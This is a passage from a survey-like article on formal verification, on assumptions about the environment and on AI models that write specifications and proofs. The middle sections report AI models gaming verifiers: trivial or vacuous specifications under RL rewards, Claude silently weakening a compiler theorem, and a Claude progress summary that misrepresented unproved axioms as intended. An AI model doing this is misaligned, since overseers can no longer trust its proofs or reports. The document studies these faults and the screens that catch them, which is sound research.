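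If the system is not yet fixed, the reviewer can start from the submitted assumption. Brenguier gives an algorithm that extends any sufficient assumption to an optimal one that permits every environment behavior the original did. He illustrates it with a protocol that resends lost packets. A designer might assume that the network never loses two packets in a row, but the protocol works unless the network loses every packet from some point on. A system synthesized under the designer's assumption would offer no guarantee after two consecutive losses. By comparing the two assumptions, the reviewer can see which behaviors the designer excluded unnecessarily.

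Computing an assumption to compare against can be impractical for large systems. For a component with n states, the usual construction of the weakest assumption can produce up to 2ⁿ states, about a million for n = 20. In Anand and colleagues' n⁴ bound, n is the number of positions in the game, which can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Even scoring assumptions can be slow. Cavezza and colleagues needed 15 hours to score 158 suggested assumptions about a bus with eight masters.

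A comparison can also mislead if there are several optimal assumptions. If the reviewer's tool computes "a guest comes to the front door" and the author has submitted "a guest comes to the back door", the mismatch is not evidence against the author. Brenguier suggests that users choose among the optimal assumptions by supplying scenarios, which are behaviours that the finished system must allow. This works only if someone other than the author of the proof supplies the scenarios. If the system is held fixed, there is only one weakest assumption, but an AI agent that writes both the system and the submitted assumption then influences what its assumption is compared with. In Brenguier's waiting example, the choice of when to act determines which harmful response the weakest assumption excludes.

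The computed assumption also covers only the signals in the model. For the robot that carries hot soup, the weakest assumption under which it stops within 1 m involves only braking, so a reviewer who computes it learns nothing about spills.

Finally, the weakest assumption may be false. If an author submits "at least 2 m/s²", which is exactly the computed weakest assumption, comparing the two reveals no unnecessary restriction, but the robot still hits the obstacle on the 1.5 m/s² floor. Weakening the assumption would not help, because the verifier would then find the collision and reject the proof. The reviewer has to measure the floor, and the designer has to slow the robot or improve its grip.

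## Experiments on AI models that write specifications and proofs

The repair tools in the previous section are designed to add assumptions. A language model can learn to do the same if its training rewards it for passing verification. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a task, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A verifier is a convenient scorer because it gives a definite result without a human judge.

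Such training can encourage different faults depending on what the model is allowed to write. If someone else supplies a fixed specification, the model cannot change the assumption, so it can pass undeservedly only through a gap in the specification or a faked proof. If the model also writes the specification, it can also strengthen the assumption or weaken the guarantee.

### Gaps in a specification that the model cannot change

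For an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, to write programs in Dafny. Dafny has a built-in verifier, and each function carries its own specification, in which "requires" clauses are preconditions and "ensures" clauses are postconditions.

Each task gave the model a description in English, a specification, and an empty function to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held out 265 for evaluation. An answer scored 1 if it compiled and verified, and 0.1 if it only compiled. It scored 0 if it altered a "requires" or "ensures" clause or used certain commands that bypass the verifier. The model therefore could not pass by narrowing the permitted inputs.

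The mean score on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 in 430 training steps. To find out why, Tan read the logged answers to five held-out tasks. Several passed verification without containing the intended algorithm. In "Cowbell Packing", the postcondition required only a result of at least 0, and the model's program returned 0 for every input. In another task, the postcondition defined a farm's remaining area through a helper function that computes it, and the model's program simply called that function.

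Dafny's verdict was correct in both cases, and the fault was in the guarantee that came with the task. The cowbell program is useless for solving the problem. The farm program still works for a user because it returns the right area, but the task no longer tests whether a model can work out the algorithm.

Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from such answers. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the specifications of 2,334 Dafny tasks, and kept the 1,149 tasks whose specifications matched their English descriptions, gave away little of the solution and were not trivial. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out score peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. This filtering also removed easy tasks with sound specifications, so the lower scores do not measure the earlier exploitation either.

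Removing faulty tasks also made training harder. The training method compares the answers to a task with one another, so it learns nothing when all of them get the same score. If each of K answers passes independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

With eight answers per task, a task the model solves 2% of the time yields a group with both passing and failing answers in about 15% of cases, and a task it solves half the time does so in over 99%. A weak postcondition raises the solve rate, so a task that would rarely yield such a mixed group yields one more often. Tan concludes that the original score rose quickly partly because the data contained many easy or exploitable tasks.

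In a later run, Tan gave a larger, 30-billion-parameter model up to four attempts at each task and showed it the verifier's errors after each failure. The model verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks at the end of training, up from 5.4%. Seeing the errors helped little within a task, since 87 of the 90 successes that Tan logged on held-out tasks came on the first attempt.

### Models that write both the assumption and the guarantee

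In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) reversed the task by giving models a finished Dafny program and having them write its specification, along with the loop invariants and other hints that the verifier needs. Under the simplest reward, a model earned points for an answer that compiled and for one that verified. This reward did not discourage "requires false", a precondition that no input satisfies.

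To measure quality separately, Yan and colleagues compared each specification with a reference and counted how many were at least as strong. Such a specification permits every input the reference permits and guarantees at least as much about the output. The table gives results on 512 held-out programs. In each cell, the first figure is the share of answers that verified, and the second is the share whose specification was at least as strong as the reference.

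| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for verifying | Extra reward for matching or beating the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.6% / 22.1% | 86.0% / 27.0% | 72.4% / 40.4% |
| 3 billion | 48.0% / 26.6% | 85.2% / 30.7% | 75.0% / 44.7% |
| 7 billion | 53.3% / 27.9% | 89.1% / 30.7% | 78.1% / 49.8% |
| 14 billion | 62.9% / 34.2% | 92.6% / 37.3% | 85.9% / 55.3% |

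When the largest model was rewarded only for answers that passed verification, the share that passed rose by almost 30 percentage points, but the share that matched the reference rose by only about 3. The faults that Yan and colleagues describe were in the guarantee, where models left out clauses they could not verify and added trivial ones, such as a postcondition that a number equals itself.

In one of their examples, a model also weakened the assumption. The program searches a square grid for a princess. The reference specification assumes that the grid contains one and guarantees that the program returns her position. The model rewarded only for passing verification dropped this assumption, so its specification covered more inputs. However, that specification guaranteed only that each coordinate is at least −1 and less than the width of the grid.

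A contradictory precondition would have earned the same reward and left less to prove. Dafny checks that code never reads outside an array even if the postcondition is trivial, but a contradictory precondition makes that check pass too. The trivial clauses that Yan and colleagues print are all postconditions and loop invariants. Perhaps the models found these first because they look more like ordinary specifications than "requires false" does, but the experiment did not aim to test this.

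### Rewards that penalise strong preconditions

The last column of the table comes from a reward that uses the two conditions given earlier for comparing a new contract with a trusted one, in this case the reference. The Dafny verifier checks both conditions. A model that narrows the permitted inputs fails the precondition check. The postcondition check assumes the reference precondition. If it assumed the model's own, "requires false" would make the implication hold for any postcondition.

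With the extra reward, 55.3% of the largest model's specifications were at least as strong as the reference, up from 37.3%, but the share that verified fell by 6.7 points. For the princess program, the model again dropped the assumption, but its specification now guaranteed that any returned position inside the grid contains the princess. The printed specification is slightly weaker than Yan and colleagues suggest, because it permits a result with exactly one coordinate equal to −1, which the reference rules out.

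The method can be only as strict as its references. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references for most of the training data, with up to ten rounds of repair until Dafny accepted each one. Such a process can accumulate unnecessary assumptions. If a reference excludes empty arrays because an early draft failed on them, a model can exclude them too without losing reward.

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with tests. They ran each program on a set of inputs, recorded the outputs, and then changed them to wrong ones. An accurate specification should reject these altered input-output pairs. Because a specification is a conditional, it accepts any output when the input violates its precondition, and the model then loses the point for that test.

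Their main example is a program that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Consider two specifications that a model might write for it:

- Specification 1 assumes that the array is not empty, and guarantees that the result is at least as large as every element.
- Specification 2 makes no assumption. It gives the same guarantee and adds that, if the array is not empty, the result is one of its elements.

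| Input | Wrong output | Specification 1 | Specification 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Specification 1 rejects one of the four wrong outputs, and Specification 2 rejects three. To reject the fourth as well and get full marks, a specification must drop the precondition, so that the empty array is permitted, and also require a result of −1 for that array.

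The complete reward adds 0.05 for an answer that contains readable code, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Specification 1 scores 0.625 and Specification 2 scores 0.875, provided both verify. Without further rules, "requires false" would reject nothing and still score 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would score 0.20. Huang and colleagues recognised that this could lead a model to settle on vacuous specifications, so they give zero to any answer that contains a clause such as "requires false" or "ensures true". Answers that change the program or tell Dafny to assume a fact without proof also get zero. A contradiction written in a form that these rules don't catch would still score 0.50.

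Huang and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 and evaluated them on 232 longer programs from a different source. With eight attempts per program, the seven-billion-parameter model produced a verified specification for 16.8% of the programs, compared with 14.2% when trained with a reward modelled on Re:Form's and 11.2% without reinforcement learning. Its score for rejecting wrong outputs was 27.0%, compared with 20.0% with the Re:Form-style reward and 21.4% without reinforcement learning.

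One program from the study, which searches a list for a name, shows why tests can be better than a reference for judging specifications. The reference specification constrained the result only when the program reported a match, so it did not rule out a missed match. A model trained on the Re:Form-style reward added a clause about the first item in the list. This made its specification stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, although the specification still allowed the program to miss a match further down. It rejected five of eight wrong outputs, whereas the specification from SpecRL rejected all eight.

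Two ablations each repeated the run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with one reward removed. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the model's score on those tests fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verifying, the score rose to 29.4%, but the share of specifications that verified fell from 4.4% to below the 1.7% the model had reached before reinforcement learning. A model can thus raise its test score by making strong claims that it cannot prove. The ablations kept the rules against vacuous clauses, so they do not show how often the model would otherwise have written "requires false".

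These tests do not penalize a precondition that excludes only inputs that crash the program, and this gap matters for environment models. Every test starts with a run of the program, and if an input makes the program fail, the language model that proposed it must revise it. If the faulty write in the AutoSOUP example crashes the program, "count < 10" would not be penalized, even though 10 may be a legitimate count. The tests also treat whatever the program returns as correct, since their purpose is to describe the program and not what its users need.

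### Preconditions that permit too much

Models' mistakes in specifications do not always make proofs easier. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had models translate 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, into preconditions and postconditions for Verus, a verifier for Rust. The models did not have to write a program or a proof. Hidden tests checked whether each precondition accepted valid inputs and rejected invalid ones, and whether each postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Many tests came from contestants who had tried to break a rival's program with an unusual input.

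The paper uses the task of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array to illustrate a precondition that is too strong. A model might require every element to be larger than the one before, which excludes arrays with repeated numbers and would let a faulty program pass. An ordinary binary search checks the middle of the array first and stops as soon as it finds the number. On the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it finds 20 at position 2, counting from 0, but the leftmost 20 is at position 1. If no number can repeat, any match is the leftmost, so the program verifies.

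The table gives the average share of tests that each model passed, and the share of problems on which it passed every test.

| Model | Accepts valid inputs | Rejects invalid inputs | Accepts correct outputs | Rejects wrong outputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.6% | 90.9% | 89.2% | 89.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 91.0% | 82.6% | 87.8% | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 67.1% | 65.8% | 65.5% | 51.1% |
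| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.2% | 38.0% | 37.8% | 34.9% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 32.9% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.5% | 35.0% | 29.7% | 28.8% | 21.5% |

Specifications that did not compile lower the scores in every column, especially for the three open models at the bottom. Even so, every model did worse at rejecting invalid inputs than at accepting valid ones, so their preconditions were more often too weak than too strong. This is the opposite of assuming an easier environment.

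The benchmark's design encouraged overly permissive specifications. While drafting, an agent could test its specification on three sample cases that a correct specification would accept, but it had no samples of invalid inputs or wrong outputs. A draft that was too strict could therefore fail the tests, while one that was too permissive would pass. The benchmark also required no proof, so the agents had nothing to gain from making one easier. The results show how well these models translate English into logic, but not what they would write if the goal were a passing proof.

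In one contest problem, the input is a list of n rectangles, and the problem statement promises that at least n − 1 of them share a common point. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted this promise from the precondition. Without it, nobody could prove a correct program correct, because the proof would also have to cover lists in which no such point exists. An agent whose proof failed for this reason would be right to add the missing assumption. An agent that cheats also adds an assumption, so a reviewer can tell the two apart only by checking the problem statement.

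Several faults were in the guarantee instead. For a problem about pairs of numbers with no common factor, GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which admits 3 and 6. The model often wrote faulty specifications for problems it understood well enough to solve. Agarwal and colleagues found 187 problems with faulty specifications on which they could also test the model's Python programs, and the programs solved 153 of them.

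The same model was also inconsistent from run to run. In each of three runs it solved between 55.9% and 57.8% of the problems. It solved 75.6% of them in at least one run, but only 34.8% in all three. Letting an agent redraft its specification until a proof passes selects from these varying attempts, and favours drafts that make the proof easier.

### Automatic screens for faked proofs

Even a good specification offers no protection if the proof assumes its conclusion. Proof languages let users declare facts without proving them, because the proof can't cover some facts about hardware or outside libraries. An agent can use the same feature to declare what it was supposed to prove, and the verifier will report success.

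*Vero*, by Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark that screens for this. It contains 43 software projects in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, with 2,705 specifications in total. In its main mode, an agent writes both the code and the proofs, but the specifications are fixed. The grader applies three kinds of screen:

- It copies only the parts that the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh copy of the project, so changes to the specifications have no effect.
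- It rejects any proof that relies on an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, unless the axiom is on an approved list.
- A set of rules and a language model look for definitions that make proofs trivial, or that let the code behave differently when it runs from how the proof describes it.

The strongest agent, GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 of the 43 projects. For 14% of the specifications it left unsolved, or roughly 2% of all specifications, the screens rejected its work as cheating because of faults in the proof or in definitions it had added. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 left about 78% of their unsolved specifications without any proof. An agent cannot fake a proof it never attempts, so the rejection rates cannot be used to rank the models by honesty.

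Ye and colleagues also report five cases in which an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The screens rightly allow this, because the specifications did not mention speed and the new code satisfied them. Agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to verify the original code. A user who needs the faster algorithm would have to make that part of the guarantee.

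*TLA-Verus*, by Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), applies similar screens to proofs about distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. One program compares the agent's file with the original task and lets the agent add proof material but not change the definitions, preconditions or postconditions. Another rejects any new fact declared without a proof. The agent runs under a separate user account, so it cannot approve its own work. Strelbytska and colleagues note that two earlier projects on Rust proofs also looked for cheating. VeruSAGE used a dedicated checker, and AlphaVerus combined fixed rules with a language model that filters the results.

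Both benchmarks also let an agent report that a task is impossible. Without this option, an agent can get past a faulty specification only by cheating. In Vero, the agent can submit a machine-checked proof that no program satisfies a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. Ye and colleagues found several errors in their benchmark this way. In TLA-Verus, the agent can argue that a property is false, and a second language model reviews the argument. In one run, the reviewer rejected such a claim and the agent then proved the property.

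Such screens work because people or an earlier program set the task, so the screens can check that the final file adds no assumptions to the original. If the agent also writes the environment model, it has to add assumptions, and a rule against unproved facts would reject the model whether or not the agent wrote it honestly. Checking the proof against a list of approved axioms does not help either, because an assumption about a floor or a network can be part of the theorem itself. For example, the proof of "if the floor allows at least 4 m/s², the robot stops in time" uses only standard axioms.

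### Models of distributed systems

Strelbytska and colleagues also had language models write the system models themselves, which comes closer to the question of who describes the environment. They started from models in TLA+, a language that engineers use to describe distributed systems, and translated them into Verus. A TLA+ model has the form

initial condition ∧ always (permitted step) ∧ fairness

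The permitted steps can include those of the network as well as the computers, such as losing a message. The fairness part contains assumptions that certain steps eventually happen. "Weak fairness" means that if a step stays possible from some point on, it eventually occurs. A translator can make the modeled environment less demanding by omitting the step that loses messages or by adding a fairness assumption that the real network does not satisfy.

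The study compared two translators on the same 16,459 pairs, each made up of a system model and a property to prove. One translator was a conventional program that applies fixed rules. The other was a language-model agent, and a second language model reviewed whether each of its translations was faithful.

| | Fixed rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs attempted | 16,459 | 16,459 |
| Not translated, or judged unprovable | 10,389 | 2,851 |
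| Remaining translations | 6,070 | 13,608 |
| Of these, trivial or vacuous | 145 (2.4%) | 1,235 (9.1%) |
| Usable tasks | 5,160 | 12,352 |

"Trivial or vacuous" means that Verus accepted the property with an empty proof. The rate was almost four times as high for the language model, but this is weak evidence that it made the environment easier. Some properties really are trivial, and the two percentages cover different sets of pairs because the fixed rules could not handle most pairs. The agent's task was also to translate the model faithfully, not to make the property pass.

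The proof costs don't clearly show that the language model's translations were easier to prove, either. The same proving agent worked on 500 pairs in both translations and proved 492 in both. The median proof cost 19% more with the language model's translation, mainly because the agent hit more compile errors. The underlying solver did about 14% less work on these translations, which could mean that they were slightly easier to prove, but could also result from the way they were written.

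The language model had more freedom because some TLA+ properties are true only under assumptions that engineers left in a separate configuration file or never wrote down, and a translator that follows fixed rules cannot supply those assumptions. Strelbytska and colleagues acknowledge that deciding when an added assumption is "fair" is still difficult. They use the reviewing model as a safeguard, but the Verus-SpecGym results give some reason for caution. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test.

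None of these six studies tests whether an AI model will deliberately describe an easier environment to pass verification. Re:Form's simplest reward could have encouraged this because it rewarded any specification that verified, but the assumptions in that study concerned the inputs to short functions. TLA-Verus used the relevant kind of formal model, but did not reward the translator for a passing proof. Language models often described the world incorrectly in the planning benchmark that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, but that benchmark tested their ability to translate.

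Re:Form's method (Yan and colleagues) could be used to answer part of the question, because it already checks each precondition separately. Its headline figure counts a specification as a success only if it passes both checks, so the failures include both assumptions that are too strong and guarantees that are too weak. Counting these failures separately for models trained only to verify would show how often they excluded inputs that the reference permits. A test on environment models would also need a reference that the AI model could not influence, such as a simulator or a record of how the real network behaved.

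## Reports from projects in which AI models wrote the proofs

In 2026, several researchers used AI models to write long proofs about real software or published mathematics, and reported what went wrong. Each project used a verifier or proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof) to determine whether the reasoning was valid. The most serious faults were in the statements the models proved and the assumptions behind them.

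### Faults that a later proof exposed

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify one stage of the CertiCoq compiler. This stage rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, adapted a human-written proof about a similar stage. It produced roughly 7,800 lines for the Rocq proof assistant in about 96 hours, with 114 human prompts.

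A compiler should translate a program that runs forever into one that also runs forever. The older proof showed this by giving each program a limited supply of "fuel", which it uses up as it runs. Whenever the source program exhausts its supply, the translated program must exhaust one at least as large. A program that runs forever exhausts any supply, so its translation must exhaust arbitrarily large ones.

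This argument fails for the new stage, because the translated program can take fewer steps than the source. In Paraskevopoulou's example, the source takes three steps and the translation takes two. If both have fuel for two steps, the source runs out but the translation finishes.

Instead of reporting this difficulty, Claude deleted the requirement of "at least as much fuel" and set the translated program's fuel to zero. Any program that starts with no fuel runs out, so the new statement was trivial to prove. It would also be true of a compiler that turned endless programs into ones that stop. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change when the work reached the top-level theorem about whole programs.

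The published theorem covers only programs that terminate. In the April 2026 blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, Paraskevopoulou reports having since used AI models to extend the proof to programs that run forever, but still warns that models can silently weaken theorem statements.

Claude had weakened a guarantee in that case, but the same project also contained a false assumption. Claude had left two gaps in the main proof to fill later, and both relied on certain variables always being different, although they can be the same. The mistake emerged when Claude had to fill the gaps, and Claude then added the missing case.

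Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) automated this kind of detection in *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*. They replace a theorem in an existing library with a model's version and recompile every later theorem that depends on it. For example, a model asked to prove that a + b = b + a might instead prove that a + b = a + b. The model's version compiles, but a later theorem whose proof swaps the two terms no longer compiles.

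Kim and colleagues tested models on 2,206 theorems from five Lean libraries. Claude Sonnet 4.5's versions compiled in 80.3% of cases, but all the later theorems that depend on them compiled in only 38.9%. Some of the difference may come from harmless changes, such as listing a theorem's inputs in another order. The test also requires later theorems, so Kim and colleagues left out any theorem with fewer than two that depend on it.

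### Assumptions that a person had to notice

A later proof does not always expose an assumption that is too strong. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to finish a proof about a garbage collector, which frees memory that another program no longer needs. The collector groups objects by age and often examines only the young ones. It therefore has to account for every pointer from an old object to a young one, or it might discard a young object still in use.

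The original proof assumed that old objects never point to young ones. This was true of the programs it covered, which never change an object after creating it. A new version of the collector had to support programs that do change objects, so it records pointers from old objects to young ones.

The program that uses the collector is part of the collector's environment, and the old assumption restricts what that program may do. Keeping the assumption would have made the new proof easier, but the proof would have excluded the programs that the new version was meant to support. Wang therefore told Codex not to add preconditions to the specifications without concrete evidence that the source program required them. Codex also had to discuss any definition before adding or changing it. Codex proposed the weaker assumption now in the proof, which is that every pointer from an old object to a young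 one is in the record.

Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. On 1 May, an audit of its premises found that the specification of the C code still contained the old assumption that no old object points to a young one. This assumption was left over from the earlier proof; Codex had not added it. Rocq accepted the theorem anyway because the old assumption implies the new one, that every such pointer is recorded. If there are no such pointers, none can be missing from the record. A proof about a program that calls the collector could have exposed the problem, since it would have had to show that the program never creates such a pointer.

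In *Assuming You Knew*, Naumann (2026) describes a model that openly proposed a stronger assumption. Naumann was using Claude Code to check a theorem about secrets in computer programs. Under the theorem, if a run of a program passes a certain safety test, an observer of that run learns no more than the program's policy allows. When Claude got stuck on one case, it suggested assuming that every run of the program passes the test. Naumann rejected the suggestion because it would make the theorem less useful, and found another argument.

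Naumann also found Claude "prone to cheating by strengthening assumptions in its lemmas", the smaller results it used to build the main proof. In one progress summary, Claude called the work substantively complete and said it rested only on axioms that the project had "always intended to keep abstract". Naumann had never intended this and wanted everything proved. Someone who read only the summary could have thought the axioms had been left unproved on purpose.

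### A list of zeros that cannot exist

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a US government reference work, into Lean. Language models check the translations in two ways. One model compares the Lean statement directly with the source. In a separate check called back-translation, a model puts the Lean statement into plain English without seeing its comments, and another model compares the English with the source.

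Formula 7.13.5 concerns the complex numbers x + iy at which a function called the Fresnel integral is zero. The reference work lists the zeros with positive x and y in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed instead that x increases along the list, and also that the list contains every such zero.

These assumptions contradict each other. Far from the origin, there are zeros x + iy with large x and with y close to 0. By symmetry, y + ix is also a zero, so there are zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0. But if the real part increases along the list, the first entry has the smallest real part on the list, so zeros with smaller real parts are missing from a list that is supposed to contain all of them.

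The models judged the translation faithful, and the proof compiled, but a review of the proof revealed the contradiction. Mei and Douglas therefore added a test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with Q, a statement about which nothing is known. If the original proof still compiles, it would prove any conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

The two assumptions about the robot's floor, that braking is at least 4 m/s² and at most 3 m/s², contradict each other. A proof can use this contradiction to conclude that the robot stops within 1 m. The same proof also establishes Q, so the test flags it. But another proof might calculate a stopping distance of 0.5 m from the lower limit alone. That calculation does not establish Q, so the test misses the contradiction. The test also misses an assumption that is false but consistent, such as "at least 4 m/s²" alone.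 It requires a finished proof. Unlike the vacuity test that replaces the guarantee with "false", it does not search for a new proof, so it takes little computation.

Language models can detect many contradictions without this test. When Mei and Douglas inserted impossible assumptions in 20 statements, GPT-5.5 flagged all 20 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 19. The contradiction in the Fresnel formula was probably harder to detect because it depends on where the function's zeros lie.

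Where possible, Mei and Douglas also calculate both sides of a formula at sample points. This catches many errors, but the points come from the range of inputs that the Lean statement permits. If that range is too narrow, the formula can still be correct at every point tested. Mei and Douglas call this a common failure. An environment model that leaves out difficult cases has the same fault.

Of 471 statements from the project and its error records, the combined checks accepted 105, of which 5 were wrong. GPT-5.5 alone accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong. But the combined checks also flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5 alone.

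### Counting what remains unproved

*Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) compares ways of verifying doubly linked lists by the number of unproved assumptions. Each item in such a list records which items come before and after it. In Verus, an unproved assumption can be either an axiom or an "assume" statement within the code.

Their first, hand-written attempt contained nine "assume" statements and three axioms. They then attempted a much more detailed specification with Claude's help, and reduced its "assume" statements from 75 to 11. This required hours of waiting and repeated prompts about things Claude had left out. They used the experience to write a "skill", a package of instructions for AI agents. The skill forbids weakening a specification to hide a fault in the code. The table shows six runs with this skill.

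| Where the list is stored | Model | "Assume" statements | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 |
| Array | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 |
| Array | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 |
| Array, with a full proof requested | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 |
| Rust's standard library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 |
| SlotMap library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 |

The two runs with no unproved assumptions show that a complete proof was possible for the array version. But these runs also used a different model from the others, so the table cannot separate the effect of the skill from that of the model.

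The counts also give every assumption equal weight. In the run with 18 "assume" statements, Claude did not prove the function that connects neighbouring items, which most of the list's operations depend on. The counts leave out preconditions, so an agent could lower its score by turning an "assume" statement into a function's precondition. Verus would then require verified code that calls that function to prove the precondition, but it cannot check callers outside the project.

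For the two library versions, the agent could not prove facts about the libraries' internal code, so it stated them as axioms. Antoneac and colleagues acknowledge that their verification of the standard-library version cannot reveal bugs in the code.

### How often, and why

These reports do not show how often models weaken statements or strengthen assumptions. None of the projects recorded every such change, and all of them had experts who knew the intended theorem. Wang describes a single case, and Naumann did not systematically analyse the logs. The reports also cannot include faults that nobody noticed.

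These reports also do not show why a model changed a statement. The original statement may have been wrong. Claude, for example, found a counterexample to one of Naumann's lemmas, which led to better definitions. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that revises statements it finds to be incorrect, and presents this as a strength. In the compiler project, Claude did not mention that the fuel requirement was missing, which made the change harder to notice but does not establish that Claude intended to deceive.

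A project can block unannounced changes without knowing why the model tried to make them. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), on proofs about the timing of computer tasks, describes an audit that rejects any change outside the proof, except for imports from trusted libraries. Like the benchmark screens described earlier, the audit requires someone to supply the right statement first.

### Assumptions at the edge of the system

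The missing fuel requirement was discovered because a later theorem needed it. If Claude had weakened the top-level theorem instead, no later proof in the project would have failed. Only someone who read that theorem, or tried to use it in another proof, could have noticed the change.

Mathematicians can often avoid this problem by proving the remaining assumptions too. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) describes a library of code written by AI agents, and it calls a result "unconditional" only once the project has proved all the result's hypotheses. Nobody can prove the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule for a floor or a user, so assumptions about them can never meet this standard.

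Someone therefore has to decide what to assume about whatever lies outside the proof. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports this need in the verification of cryptographic code. AI provers handled many routine steps, but people had to choose the axioms for external interfaces, which the paper describes as a design decision rather than a matter of proof search. If an AI agent makes that decision for a robot, it can assume braking of "at least 4 m/s²", and no later theorem will require it to show that the floor makes this possible.

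## Verified systems that failed in use, and monitoring of assumptions

A false assumption about the outside world can survive verification and cause trouble only when the system runs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for such trouble in three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each prototype copies its data to several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. In each, a "shim layer" of mostly unverified code connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system.

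Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. They read the code to find out what the proofs relied on, ran the servers while a program disturbed the network and the disk, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server expects to receive each request in one piece, and fails when it receives only part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooks a crash of the prover and reports that the program is correct |
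| Specification | 2 | Nothing requires the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

All the bugs in the shim layer were mismatches between what the verified code assumed and what the shim layer did. In the assume-guarantee rule, premise 1 held and premise 2 was false. Chapar, for example, uses an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. When the network delivered an old update twice, a server applied it again and overwrote newer data. A user could then see the reply to a message but not the message itself. Chapar's developers answered that the system is consistent if the network behaves as their model describes, which is correct but only restates premise 1.

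In one case, code from the verified part of Verdi crashed. If a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that lists the missing requests ran out of stack memory. The model used in the proof did not include memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs. They caution against comparing the totals, since those systems are larger and have far more users. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after such a long search is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

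### Two correct proofs and an insecure Wi-Fi protocol

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, called a handshake, to agree on a new encryption key. Vanhoef (2017) points out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that researchers had proved that this key stays secret and the encryption protocol is secure. Apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the handshake in more than a decade.

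The encryption proofs assume that nonces never repeat, as *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) explains. A nonce is a number that the sender should use only once with each key, and Wi-Fi devices get theirs by counting packets. The key and the nonce together determine a string of bits, k, which the sender combines with the message m by the operation "exclusive or", written ⊕. If two messages use the same k, an eavesdropper can remove it:

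(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Anyone who knows or guesses one of the messages can then read the other.

In Vanhoef's attack, the attacker stops the fourth message from reaching the access point, so the access point resends the third. When the device receives the third message again, it reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter, so its next packets reuse earlier nonces.

The attack is consistent with both proofs. The key is still secret, and the encryption is secure if nonces do not repeat. But the model of the handshake left out key installation, so nobody had shown that the handshake met that condition.

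*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) closed this gap with the first model detailed enough to detect the attack. The model covers the handshake and the encryption together, and lets the attacker exploit repeated nonces. The attack appears in the model without countermeasures, and the paper proves that certain countermeasures prevent it. However, the paper's authors already knew which step the model had to include.

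### Recent failures

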